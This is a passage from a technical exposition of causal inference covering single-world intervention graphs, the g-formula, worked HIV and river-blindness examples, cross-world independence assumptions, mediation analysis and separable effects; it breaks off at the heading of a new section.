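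The single-world model above allows interventions on every variable, including severity. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) gives a version that needs interventions only on the variables that investigators regard as treatments. This version lists the variables so that causes come before their effects, and considers a hypothetical intervention that imposes a value on every treatment. The local Markov property then requires that the distribution of each variable, given the natural values of all earlier variables, depends only on its direct causes. It depends on the imposed values of the direct causes that are treatments and on the natural values of the rest.

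This requirement has several parts. Suppose a patient may take a first dose (A₀), then has symptoms (L₁), may take a second dose (A₁), and then recovers or does not (Y). The first dose affects recovery only through the symptoms.

| Part of the property | What it requires in the example |
|---|---|
| Later interventions do not matter | The distribution of symptoms is the same whatever second dose someone imposes. |
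| Direct causes screen off earlier interventions | Given the symptoms and the imposed second dose, recovery does not depend on the imposed first dose. |
| Direct causes screen off earlier natural values | Given the same things, recovery does not depend on the first dose the patient would have chosen. |
| Ignorability | Given the same things, recovery does not depend on the second dose the patient would have chosen. |

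Richardson and Robins state all of this about distributions, not individuals. They do the same with consistency, requiring only that

P(Y(a) = y, A(a) = a) = P(Y = y, A = a),

where A(a) is the natural value just before the intervention. So imposing a treatment on people who were about to take it anyway must leave the distribution of their outcomes unchanged, even if some individual outcomes change. This version also permits a weaker reading of missing arrows. Under recursive substitution, a missing arrow means that a variable has no direct effect on anybody. Under the distributional version, it can mean that any direct effects on individuals leave the population distribution the same.

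### The extended g-formula

The local Markov property and consistency identify the joint distribution of everything on a SWIG. In the severity example, let a* be the treatment a patient would naturally take and a the treatment someone imposes. Then

P(L = l, A = a*, Y(a) = y)

= P(l) P(a* | l) P(Y(a) = y | L = l, A = a*)

= P(l) P(a* | l) P(Y(a) = y | L = l, A = a), by ignorability,

= P(l) P(a* | l) P(y | a, l), by consistency.

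The last line is the extended g-formula. It has the same factors as the ordinary factorization, P(l) P(a | l) P(y | a, l), except that the outcome depends on the imposed treatment, while the middle factor still describes the natural one. In larger graphs, each treatment's imposed value likewise replaces its natural value wherever the treatment acts as a cause, but the treatment's own factor still describes its natural value. The positivity condition is again that all the conditional probabilities on the right are defined.

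As an example, take the severely ill patients whom doctors left untreated. The probability that a patient belongs to this group and would recover with the drug is

P(L = severe) × P(A = 0 | severe) × P(Y = 1 | A = 1, severe) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04,

or 40 of the 1,000 patients. Similarly, 400 × 0.8 = 320 of the mild, untreated patients would recover with the drug. That makes 360 recoveries among the 500 untreated patients, compared with the 300 who actually recovered, so the effect on the untreated is 0.12. The ordinary g-formula comes from summing over a*, which removes the natural value of treatment. Summing over l as well gives the standardization formula.

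### The Markov property of the observed data as a theorem

The local Markov property concerns variables under an intervention. Richardson and Robins prove that this property, together with consistency, implies the ordinary Markov assumption about variables as they actually occur, so the ordinary assumption does not have to be made separately.

The chain A → M → Y shows why. Suppose the drug is the only treatment. The local Markov property implies that P(Y(a) = y | M(a) = m, A = a*) depends only on m. Among people who would naturally have taken a (a* = a), consistency implies that blood pressure and stroke outcomes under the intervention have the same distribution as the recorded ones. Therefore P(Y = y | M = m, A = a) also depends only on m, so Y ⊥ A | M in the records.

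Investigators can test this. If treated and untreated people with the same blood pressure have different stroke rates, either the graph's assumptions or consistency must be wrong. Equal rates are much weaker evidence that both hold, because data can satisfy the ordinary Markov assumption even when ignorability fails.

The 2023 theorem corrects an earlier mistake. *Single World Intervention Graphs (SWIGs)* (2013), the working paper that introduced these graphs, used a weaker local property that did not require a variable's distribution to be unaffected by imposed treatments that are not its direct causes. Suppose a coin assigns the drug, and the drug affects strokes both directly and through blood pressure. Given M(a), the stroke risk under an imposed treatment doesn't depend on how the coin landed, so the weaker property holds for the chain A → M → Y. But the risk does depend on a, and treated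 and untreated people with the same blood pressure have different stroke rates in the records. Richardson and Robins note that two propositions and part of a theorem in the 2013 paper are therefore incorrect, and prove corrected versions. The problem doesn't arise if the model allows interventions on every variable.

### A two-stage trial

The g-formula is most useful when treatment affects a covariate that then influences later treatment. A standard textbook example uses invented data on 32,000 people with HIV. In the first month, people are assigned to treatment (A₀ = 1) or no treatment (A₀ = 0) by coin flip. A month later, doctors measure each person's CD4 count, the number of certain immune cells that HIV destroys, and record whether it is high (L₁ = 0) or low (L₁ = 1). Treatment is then randomly assigned again (A₁ = 1), with probability 0.4 for people with high counts and 0.8 for people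 with low counts. The outcome Y is a health score, where higher is better.

| People | A₀ | L₁ | A₁ | Mean of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 (high) | 0 | 84 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 (high) | 1 | 84 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 1 (low) | 0 | 52 |
| 9,600 | 0 | 1 (low) | 1 | 52 |
| 4,800 | 1 | 0 (high) | 0 | 76 |
| 3,200 | 1 | 0 (high) | 1 | 76 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1 (low) | 0 | 44 |
| 6,400 | 1 | 1 (low) | 1 | 44 |

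In this example, treatment improves CD4 counts but has no effect on anybody's health score. An unmeasured variable U, the severity of a person's immune damage, affects both CD4 counts and health scores. The question is whether an analyst who doesn't know these facts can correctly find an effect of zero on the health score when comparing treatment at both times with treatment at neither.

Each person now has potential outcomes Y(a₀, a₁), one for each pair of treatments. Splitting both treatments gives a SWIG in which no arrows touch A₀ and the rest of the graph includes

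A₁(a₀) ← L₁(a₀) ← U → Y(a₀, a₁).

Here A₁(a₀) is the second treatment a person would be assigned after receiving a₀ in the first month. The SWIG implies two sequential independences:

A₀ ⊥ Y(a₀, a₁),

A₁(a₀) ⊥ Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀, L₁(a₀).

Among people who received a₀ in the first month, consistency lets us write the condition on the second treatment using the recorded A₁ and L₁, as A₁ ⊥ Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀ = a₀, L₁. The random assignments guarantee both independences. In an observational study, researchers would have to assume them and would need records of everything that influenced treatment at each stage and also predicts the outcome.

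The g-formula for two treatments uses the independences one at a time:

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = E[Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀ = a₀], because A₀ is random,

= Σₗ E[Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀ = a₀, L₁ = l] P(L₁ = l | A₀ = a₀), by averaging over CD4 counts,

= Σₗ E[Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀ = a₀, L₁ = l, A₁ = a₁] P(L₁ = l | A₀ = a₀), because A₁ is random given the past,

= Σₗ E[Y | A₀ = a₀, L₁ = l, A₁ = a₁] P(L₁ = l | A₀ = a₀), by consistency.

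Half the people who got treatment in the first month have low counts a month later, compared with three quarters of those who did not. So

E[Y(1, 1)] = 76 × 0.50 + 44 × 0.50 = 60,

E[Y(0, 0)] = 84 × 0.25 + 52 × 0.75 = 60,

and the effect is correctly zero. More familiar analyses of the same table go wrong.

| Analysis | Always treated | Never treated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 54.7 | 68.0 | −13.3 |
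| Among people with high counts | 76 | 84 | −8 |
| Among people with low counts | 44 | 52 | −8 |
| g-formula | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The unadjusted comparison is confounded because people with low counts have worse health and are more likely to get the second treatment. Comparing people with the same count removes this confounding but introduces another bias, because the count is a collider between the first treatment and immune damage.

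The following population, for example, would produce the table. Half the people would have low counts with or without the first treatment, and their mean score is 44. A quarter would have low counts only without it, and their mean is 68. The last quarter would have high counts either way, and their mean is 84. The first treatment moves the people with a mean of 68 from the low-count group to the high-count group. Losing them lowers the low-count mean from 52 to 44, and gaining them lowers the high-count mean from 84 to 76, so both groups look 8 points worse although nobody's score has changed.

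Averaging the two comparisons can't fix this, since any weighted average of −8 and −8 is −8. A regression that includes the CD4 count as a predictor has the same problem. The g-formula avoids it by using a separate distribution of CD4 counts for each treatment plan, P(L₁ = l | A₀ = a₀), so the plan's effect includes the first treatment's effect on CD4.

Weighting each person by one divided by the probability of their whole treatment history also gives the correct mean. People treated both times get a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 if their count was high and 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 if it was low. The two groups, 3,200 people with high counts and 6,400 with low counts, then represent 16,000 people each, and the weighted mean is again 60.

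The g-formula can also evaluate adaptive plans, such as giving no treatment in the first month and then treating only people with low CD4 counts. The analyst uses the row for A₁ = 0 when the count is high and the row for A₁ = 1 when it is low, which gives 84 × 0.25 + 52 × 0.75 = 60. Adaptive plans need a somewhat stronger assumption because the CD4 count determines the later treatment. The first treatment must be independent of the potential CD4 counts and health scores jointly, which random assignment also guarantees.

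Even specialists can misjudge sequential independences, as Pearl did in an example in his 2009 book on causality. In the example, a hidden variable affects both the intermediate covariate and the later treatment, A₁. Pearl concluded that A₁ was not ignorable and that one of Robins's claims was therefore false. Richardson and Robins show with a SWIG that the independence holds. Pearl had correctly found that A₁ and Y(a₀, a₁) are dependent given the recorded covariate and first treatment, but the g-formula requires independence only among people whose first treatment was a₀. For everyone else, the recorded covariate is not the one they would have had under a₀, so conditioning on it doesn't block the path.

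### Hidden common causes

The extended g-formula identifies the distribution of every variable on a SWIG if the data include all the variables on the original graph. When some are missing, the formula still holds, but analysts can't calculate all its factors. In the simplest case, an unmeasured variable H affects both the treatment A and the outcome Y. The SWIG then contains the open path A ← H → Y(a), and without further assumptions, analysts can only bound the distribution of Y(a), not identify it.

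A hidden common cause does not bias the g-formula if the recorded covariates block every path that it opens. In the HIV trial, nobody measured immune damage (U), but the CD4 count blocked its connection with the second treatment. If doctors had chosen the second treatment based on unrecorded signs of immune damage, the path A₁(a₀) ← U → Y(a₀, a₁) would be open and the g-formula would generally give the wrong answer.

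Sometimes the answer depends on an arrow between two recorded variables. Suppose that in an observational version of the HIV study a hidden variable W, such as access to good care, affects both the first treatment and the CD4 count. The path

A₀ ← W → L₁(a₀) ← U → Y(a₀, a₁)

is blocked at the CD4 count, a collider, so the g-formula still gives the correct mean for always or never treating. If the CD4 count also directly affects the health score, the path A₀ ← W → L₁(a₀) → Y(a₀, a₁) is open and these means are no longer identified. Richardson uses a similar pair of graphs to show how adding one arrow can prevent identification. Adaptive plans fail even without the extra arrow if the second treatment affects health, because such plans make the second treatment depend on the CD4 count.

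Hidden causes can also leave the joint distribution of two outcomes under treatment unidentified even when each outcome's separate distribution is identified. Shpitser and colleagues give an example of such a graph with one treatment. Suppose a drug affects blood pressure but not sleep. Unmeasured anxiety affects sleep and who takes the drug, and unmeasured diet affects sleep and blood pressure. The distribution of blood pressure if everyone took the drug is the same as among people who actually took it, because anxiety doesn't affect blood pressure. The distribution of sleep would be the same as in the observed data, because the drug doesn't affect sleep. But how often high blood pressure and poor sleep would occur together if everyone took the drug is not identified. Drug users' sleep is unrepresentative because of their anxiety, and among people who slept equally well, diet and anxiety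 are associated.

In other cases, measuring a variable between treatment and outcome makes up for an unmeasured common cause. Suppose doctors prescribe an antibiotic to half their patients, more often to frail ones. Frailty isn't in the records, and it makes people less likely to return to work within a month. The antibiotic affects the return to work only by clearing the infection, and frailty does not affect whether the infection clears.

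| Group | Infection cleared | Back at work, if cleared | Back at work, if not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 80% | 58% | 28% |
| No antibiotic | 20% | 82% | 52% |

Frailty confounds the direct comparison of return-to-work rates, which makes the antibiotic look harmful: 52% of patients who took it are back at work, compared with 58% of the others. But the comparison of clearance rates, 80% with the antibiotic and 20% without, is free of confounding. To find the effect of clearance on returning to work, we can standardize over the antibiotic, which blocks the path through frailty. If everyone's infection cleared, 0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 82% = 70% would return to work, and if nobody's did, 40% would. If everyone took the antibiotic, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% would return to work, and if nobody did, 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46% would. The antibiotic raises the rate by 18 percentage points.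 This method, Pearl's front-door adjustment, depends heavily on its two exclusions. If frailty also slowed the clearing of infections, or the antibiotic had side effects that kept people at home, the figure of 18 points could be wrong.

The potential outcome calculus is a set of rules for finding such derivations. One rule drops an observed variable from the conditioning set when the SWIG shows that it is irrelevant. Another generalizes ignorability, replacing an imposed value with an observed one when the SWIG d-separates the natural value from the outcome. The third drops an intervention that has no directed path to the outcome. In the front-door example, let M indicate whether the infection cleared. The ignorability rule turns P(Y(a) = y | M(a) = m) into P(Y(a, m) = y). Dropping the irrelevant intervention then gives P(Y(m) = y), which can be identified by standardizing over the antibiotic.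 *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) proves that the calculus is equivalent to Pearl's do-calculus for ordinary questions about interventions. Because it has separate symbols for natural and imposed values, it can also express questions that the do-calculus cannot, such as how people who took a treatment would have fared without it. *Partially Intervenable Causal Models* (2021) extends the rules to systems in which only some variables are open to intervention.

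Shpitser and colleagues use the calculus to build an algorithm, so analysts don't have to search for a derivation by trial and error. Given a graph with hidden variables, the algorithm either expresses the distribution of the chosen potential outcomes in terms of the observed data or reports failure. The algorithm is complete, meaning that it fails only when the graph's assumptions do not identify that distribution, in which case a larger sample of the same variables would not help.

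## Independence within one hypothetical world and across several

The single-world model is enough to identify the effects of interventions, but many users of structural equations also assume that the error terms of all the equations are mutually independent. This is the independent-errors model associated with Judea Pearl, or NPSEM-IE ("nonparametric structural equation model with independent errors"). Whenever the single-world model identifies the effect of an intervention, the independent-errors model gives the same answer. It also identifies some quantities that the single-world model does not, mainly about how a treatment produces its effect.

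### The assumptions side by side

In the severity example, the structural equations are

L = f_L(ε_L), A = f_A(L, ε_A), Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y).

The error ε_A covers everything else that influences treatment. It determines the pair A(0) and A(1), the treatments a patient would get with a mild illness and with a severe one. Similarly, ε_Y determines the four outcomes Y(a, l). Independent errors therefore mean independence between L, the pair of treatments and the group of four outcomes.

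| | Single-world model | Independent-errors model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | For each l and a, the three variables L, A(l) and Y(a, l) are mutually independent | L, the pair (A(0), A(1)) and the four Y(a, l) taken together are mutually independent |
| Treatment if severely ill ⊥ outcome if severely ill | Required | Required |
| Treatment if severely ill ⊥ outcome if mildly ill | Not required | Required |

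The last row is a cross-world independence, because no patient's illness is both severe and mild. This independence could fail if severely ill patients had to go into hospital to get the drug. People who hate leaving home would often refuse, and they might also recover better from a mild illness because they stay in bed. Their dislike of leaving home would then link A(1) with Y(a, 0). Every single-world assumption could still hold if this dislike affected neither recovery from severe illness nor treatment of mild illness.

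### Counting the restrictions

If L, A and Y each take two values, every patient has seven counterfactuals, with 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of values. Their joint distribution has 127 free parameters, because the 128 probabilities must sum to one. We can also specify this distribution by giving, for each of the 127 non-empty subsets of the seven variables, the probability that every variable in the subset equals 1. Independence makes some of these probabilities products of others. For example, if L ⊥ A(1), then P(L = 1, A(1) = 1) = P(L = 1) × P(A(1) = 1).

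| Subsets of the seven counterfactuals | Number | Single-world model | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable alone | 7 | free | free |
| Two or three variables from the same world, such as A(1) and Y(0, 1) | 14 | fixed | fixed |
| Versions of one variable from different worlds, such as A(0) and A(1) | 12 | free | free |
| All other combinations, such as A(1) and Y(0, 0) | 94 | free | fixed |
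| Free numbers in total | 127 | 113 | 19 |

The single-world model imposes 14 restrictions: two on L and A(l), four on L and Y(a, l), four on A(l) and Y(a, l), and four on all three together. The independent-errors model leaves one free parameter for L, three for the pair of A(l) variables, and 15 for the four Y(a, l) variables.

Shpitser and colleagues also report a difference of 94. With four binary variables and every possible arrow, there are 15 counterfactuals, and specifying their joint distribution takes 32,767 numbers. The single-world model leaves 32,697 of these free and the independent-errors model leaves 274, a difference of 32,423. This difference grows doubly exponentially as variables are added.

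Wang and colleagues get different counts because they start from a different assumption. Conditional ignorability, A ⊥ Y(a) | L, imposes one restriction for each of the four combinations of a and l, which leaves 123 free numbers. The strong version, A ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1)) | L, adds one more for each of the two severity groups and leaves 121. The single-world model leaves 113 because it includes the four restrictions of conditional ignorability and adds ten about interventions on severity. It doesn't include the two that make ignorability strong, because those involve Y(0) and Y(1) together. Wang and colleagues calculate that independent errors impose 104 restrictions beyond conditional ignorability. Ten of these are single-world and the other 94 are cross-world.

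### What an experiment could check

The experiment described earlier, which records each natural value just before replacing it, can test the single-world assumptions. Repeating it for each l and a would reveal the 21 numbers in the first two rows of the table, and these are enough to check all 14 single-world restrictions.

The other 106 numbers would remain unknown no matter how many patients took part. To check whether A(1) is independent of Y(a, 0), the investigator would need to see both what treatment a patient gets when severely ill and how the same patient does after being only mildly ill. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, note that one could observe such combinations by returning each person to their state before the first intervention. This is usually impossible, most obviously when the outcome is death.

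Even the single-world test depends on being able to observe a natural value and replace it before it has any effect. Someone who doubts that this is possible can use a weaker model, which Robins and Richardson call the minimal counterfactual model. Suppose there are three treatments, a, b and c. For Y(a), the minimal model assumes only that people who would naturally take a have the same distribution of Y(a) as everyone else, which is enough to identify that distribution. The single-world model also requires people who would take b to have the same distribution of Y(a) as people who would take c. With only two treatments, the models are the same.

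### The mediation formula

The extra assumptions are most useful in mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. A hypothetical trial randomly assigns smokers to continue smoking (A = 1) or quit (A = 0). Investigators test everyone for hypertension (M) after a year and record heart attacks (Y) during the following year. They want to know how much of the effect of smoking on heart attacks does not pass through hypertension.

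One possible answer is the controlled direct effect, E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)], which compares smoking with quitting with everyone's hypertension status set to m. The single-world model identifies this effect, but it can differ between m = 0 and m = 1, and it doesn't divide the total effect of smoking into parts.

The pure direct effect, which Robins and Greenland defined in 1992, does divide the total effect. Pearl calls it the natural direct effect. It uses the nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)), which is the outcome a person would have if they smoked but had the hypertension status they would have had after quitting:

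E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = {E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]} + {E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]}.

The first difference on the right is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) cites Pearl's example of an American discrimination case. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else the same. Here the mediator is whatever an employer may legitimately consider, such as qualifications.

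E[Y(1)] and E[Y(0)] come straight from the trial, so the difficulty is E[Y(1, M(0))]. Pearl showed in 2001 that independent errors identify it:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] P(M(0) = m), by averaging over M(0),

= Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] P(M(0) = m), **because Y(1, m) ⊥ M(0)**,

= Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] P(M = m | A = 0), by single-world independence and consistency.

The result is the mediation formula. The step in bold is the only one that requires a cross-world assumption. This step follows from independent errors because M(0) depends only on ε_M and Y(1, m) depends only on ε_Y. The single-world model requires Y(1, m) ⊥ M(1) and Y(0, m) ⊥ M(0) but doesn't relate Y(1, m) to M(0).

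Suppose the trial gives these results:

| Group | Have hypertension | Heart attack risk, with hypertension | Heart attack risk, without | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued smoking | 40% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| Quit | 20% | 6% | 3% | 3.6% |

The formula combines the smokers' risks with the quitters' rate of hypertension, which gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%. The total effect of 3.4 percentage points is then the sum of a direct effect of 2.4 points and an indirect effect of 1 point.

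### A case where only the cross-world step fails

Robins and colleagues describe an invented study of river blindness in which the mediation formula is wrong even though every single-world assumption holds. The drug ivermectin kills the larvae that cause the disease, but in some patients the dying larvae provoke an immune reaction that damages the eye. A random sample of people enter a trial (A = 1) that randomly assigns ivermectin (M) and gives everyone in it access to a clinic that treats the reaction. Everyone else (A = 0) decides whether to buy ivermectin from local shops and has no access to the clinic. The outcome Y is poor vision nine months later.

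People also differ in how willing they are to accept medical care, which nobody records. Suppose half are keen and half are reluctant, with these probabilities:

| | Keen | Reluctant | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would buy ivermectin outside the trial | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Poor vision without ivermectin | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Poor vision with ivermectin but no clinic | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Poor vision with ivermectin and a clinic | 10% | 30% | 20% |

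Outside the trial, keenness affects who takes ivermectin, but it doesn't affect the results of taking it because there is no clinic to visit. Inside the trial, keenness affects vision because only keen people use the clinic, but a coin flip decides who gets ivermectin. So M(0) is independent of Y(0, m), and M(1) of Y(1, m). But M(0) is not independent of Y(1, 1), because people who would buy ivermectin outside the trial are mostly those who would benefit from a clinic.

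Y(1, M(0)) is a person's outcome if they had access to the clinic but made their own decision about ivermectin. The rate of poor vision would then be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% among the keen and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 40% = 38% among the reluctant, or 27% overall. The mediation formula gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%. The clinic's direct effect is a reduction of 8 percentage points from the 35% rate outside the trial, but the formula gives a reduction of 5.

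### The dispute over independent errors

A defender of independent errors can reply that the graph was wrong to omit keenness, which is a common cause because it enters the equations for both ivermectin and vision. With keenness on the graph, the errors can be independent, and the model correctly implies that data on A, M and Y alone do not identify the direct effect. Robins and Richardson describe a philosophical position that supports this reply, namely that all dependence between the counterfactuals of different variables is due to common causes, and that the graph should include them.

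This fits Pearl's view of a causal system as a set of autonomous mechanisms, one per variable. Wang and colleagues trace this view to classical physics and engineering, where equations determine what happens and randomness reflects ignorance of the inputs. Shpitser and colleagues agree that independent errors are natural for a closed system. A programmer who simulates every variable in a model, for example, would normally draw a separate random number for each. Pearl also rejects the slogan "no causation without manipulation," replying "Causation without manipulation? You bet!" (quoted in Chen and Lin, 2025, *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*).

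But autonomy does not imply independent errors. Autonomy holds in the river blindness example because imposing a treatment leaves the other equations unchanged. Independent errors also require that no variable omitted from the graph enters more than one equation, and autonomous mechanisms can share an unmeasured input.

Robins and Richardson object that investigators could be wrong about this without any way to find out. If keenness affected both the use of ivermectin and its results outside the trial, an experiment that randomly assigned ivermectin there would reveal the problem, because its results would differ from the observational data. But in the example, every experiment that imposes values of A and M would give the results the independent-errors model predicts. An investigator who assumed the model would report a reduction of 5 points, and no experiment on the same variables could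 correct the error. Robins and Richardson therefore think that such a model weakens the connection between causal claims and experiments. Richardson and Robins say they share Philip Dawid's aim of making causal assumptions transparent and testable, though he does without counterfactuals.

Robins and Richardson also acknowledge the limits of their standard. An experiment that is possible in principle may be unethical or infeasible, its participants may differ from the people in the observational study, and nobody can verify that its interventions were ideal. Many philosophers of science therefore reject a sharp division between testable and untestable causal claims.

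The main practical question is whether investigators can know that a graph includes every common cause, even one that never affects both variables in the same world. Even conditional ignorability requires knowing how people choose treatment and what affects their recovery, which is hard. Wang and colleagues observe that many statisticians consider independent errors a mild assumption and the absence of unmeasured confounding an extremely strong one, although independent errors are the much stronger assumption. Investigators have little reason to assume more than single-world independence when estimating average effects, including those of treatments repeated over time, because the g-formula needs only single-world assumptions.

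### Bounds on the direct effect

Without the cross-world assumption, the data still limit the direct effect. Let pₘ be P(M = m | A = 0) and let qₘ be P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m). For binary variables, Robins and Richardson derive

Σₘ max{0, pₘ + qₘ − 1} ≤ E[Y(1, M(0))] ≤ Σₘ min{pₘ, qₘ}.

In the river blindness study, 50% of people would take ivermectin on their own, and 20% would have poor vision if they had ivermectin and a clinic, so between 0% and 20% of people could belong to both groups. Likewise, 50% would not take ivermectin on their own, and 40% would have poor vision with a clinic but no ivermectin, so the overlap is between 0% and 40%. Adding these ranges puts E[Y(1, M(0))] between 0% and 60%. The direct effect is therefore between −35 and +25 percentage points, which doesn't show whether the clinic helps.

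The bounds are narrower when the mediator rarely varies without treatment. If only 5% of people would take ivermectin on their own, E[Y(1, M(0))] must lie between 35% and 45%. If nobody would, both bounds equal 40%.

Robins and Richardson call these bounds sharp, meaning that they cannot be improved, but Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, say they are valid but not necessarily sharp. For three binary variables under the single-world model alone, Robins and Richardson appear to be right. We can let M(1), Y(0, 0) and Y(0, 1) be independent of everything else and let Y(1, 0) and Y(1, 1) depend on M(0) as strongly as their overall rates allow. This satisfies every single-world assumption, reproduces the data and reaches either bound.

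### Separable effects and nicotine-free cigarettes

Pearl's main defense of the pure direct effect was practical. Suppose manufacturers will soon sell cigarettes without nicotine, and we want to use the smoking trial to predict how many heart attacks people who smoke them will have. Suppose also that nicotine affects heart attacks only through hypertension, and that the other components of smoke don't affect hypertension. People who smoke the new cigarettes would then have the hypertension status they would have had as nonsmokers, but the other risks of smokers, so their outcome would be Y(1, M(0)).

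Robins and Richardson noticed that this story describes an intervention on nicotine, which is not a variable in the original graph. They added it by splitting smoking into nicotine (N) and everything else (O). In the trial, smokers get both and quitters get neither, so N = O = A. On the expanded graph, N affects only M, while O and M affect Y. If nobody got nicotine but everyone got the rest, the single-world model for this graph implies that

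P(M = m, Y = y) under n = 0 and o = 1

= P(M = m | N = 0) × P(Y = y | O = 1, M = m)

= P(M = m | A = 0) × P(Y = y | A = 1, M = m).

Averaging Y over this distribution gives the mediation formula again, and so the same prediction of 6%. Nobody in the trial smoked a nicotine-free cigarette, but quitters show how often hypertension occurs without nicotine, and smokers show the risk of a heart attack from the other components at each hypertension status.

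Splitting the treatment turns the cross-world assumption into a single-world one. M(0) is hypertension status without nicotine, and Y(1, m) is the outcome with the other components and hypertension status m. Both belong to the world in which people smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. Once these cigarettes exist, investigators can therefore test the prediction by randomly assigning some smokers to use them. Effects defined this way are called separable effects.

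The test could also refute the prediction. Robins and Richardson imagine a substance produced by the body that lowers blood pressure through a receptor that nicotine blocks, and that damages the heart's arteries only when tar is present. It affects only the arteries in ordinary smokers and only blood pressure in nonsmokers. In smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes it would affect both, making it a common cause of hypertension status and heart attacks. The 6% would then be wrong even if the original trial satisfied every single-world assumption for A, M and Y.

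In the river blindness study, the components are access to the clinic and random assignment of ivermectin. An investigator could offer the clinic to people who choose for themselves whether to take ivermectin, and would then observe the correct rate of 27%. Robins and colleagues add that these people would have to choose before hearing about the clinic, since knowing about it might change their choice.

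*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that the identification result extends easily from randomized to observational studies, where investigators must also adjust for common causes of treatment and the other variables. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) applies separable effects to distinguish the effects of an operation from those of the accompanying anesthesia.

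### Limits of splitting the treatment

Some treatments are hard to split even in imagination. Suppose nicotine itself raised blood pressure through receptors in the neck and damaged arteries through identical receptors in the heart. To separate these effects, Robins and Richardson imagine chemically tagged nicotine and a "nano-cage" that keeps it away from the neck. Readers who require causal questions to correspond to possible interventions might conclude that the direct effect has no clear meaning here, while those who share Pearl's view might take the example as evidence that causation does not depend on manipulation.

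Splitting the treatment also doesn't solve the problem of unmeasured common causes of mediator and outcome. Breum and colleagues find that when such causes may be present, the sharp bounds on separable effects are the same as the existing bounds on natural effects.

If treatment affects a measured common cause of the mediator and the outcome, the pure direct effect can't be identified even when the errors are independent. Suppose smoking damages the kidneys, and kidney damage affects both hypertension and heart attacks. Y(1, M(0)) then involves both the kidney damage a person would have with smoking and the damage they would have without it. The effect of nicotine-free cigarettes may still be identified, but the formula depends on which component damages the kidneys. The analyst uses the rate of kidney damage among quitters if only nicotine causes it, and the rate among smokers if only the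 other components do. If both do, the trial can't identify the effect, because no participant was exposed to one without the other.

### Does the formula measure mediation?

Investigators can also replace M(0) with a random draw from its distribution. The resulting interventional effects describe what would happen if someone assigned mediator values by lottery. In the river blindness study, this means giving ivermectin to a random half of the population and opening the clinic to everyone. The rate of poor vision would then be 30%, which the mediation formula gives correctly under single-world assumptions alone. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, doubt that anyone would carry out such a policy, because doctors rarely assign treatment by lottery.

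An interventional indirect effect can also be nonzero when the treatment doesn't work through the mediator for anyone. Chen and Lin use Miles's criterion that an indirect effect should be zero if, for every person, either treatment doesn't affect the mediator or the mediator doesn't affect the outcome. One example has four equally common types of people, none of whom would have the outcome without treatment.

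| Type | M(0) | M(1) | Y(1, 0) | Y(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment changes the mediator only in people of type 3, and the mediator does not affect their outcome. If treatment is randomized, the single-world assumptions hold because M(1) is 1 for half of the people whose outcome depends on the mediator and half of those whose outcome does not. Treatment raises the rate of the outcome from 0% to 25%, and the whole increase occurs in type 1, whose mediator never changes. But the mediation formula gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% for E[Y(1, M(0))], which would mean that half of the effect goes through the mediator.

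Chen and Lin show that separable effects can fail the same criterion. These effects meet it if one component has no direct effect on anybody's outcome and the other has no effect on anybody's mediator. But a trial of the separate components can only show that such effects are absent on average, since individual effects could cancel out. Chen and Lin conclude that the natural indirect effect is the most fundamental of the three measures, and that investigators have to trade a mechanistic interpretation against the ability to test their assumptions.

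How much this matters depends on the question. A health agency deciding whether to allow nicotine-free cigarettes needs to know how many heart attacks they would cause, and it can learn this from a separable effect even if the causal pathway differs from person to person. A biologist who wants to know whether smoking harms people by raising their blood pressure needs the natural effect, which requires an assumption about individuals that a trial can't confirm.

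Nabi and Benkeser describe a special case in which investigators might avoid this choice. Suppose a community chlorinates its water (A = 1), M indicates *E. coli* at a household's tap, and Y indicates stomach illness. Let S = 1 if there is a source of fecal contamination upstream. If a source always contaminates the tap when the water is unchlorinated, and taps without a source are never contaminated, then S equals M(0). So

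E[Y(1, M(0))] = P(S = 1) E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1] + P(S = 0) E[Y(1, 0) | S = 0].

Each term on the right involves only one world, because S is a fact about the household before chlorination. Investigators who record S can look for contradictions, either a contaminated tap without an upstream source or a clean, unchlorinated tap with one. They still need single-world assumptions to estimate the two means, particularly E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1], which depends on households whose taps remain contaminated despite chlorination. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers exist in most applications. For hypertension, an investigator would need a pre-trial measurement that perfectly predicts who will have high blood pressure after quitting.

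## Why individual effects stay unidentified

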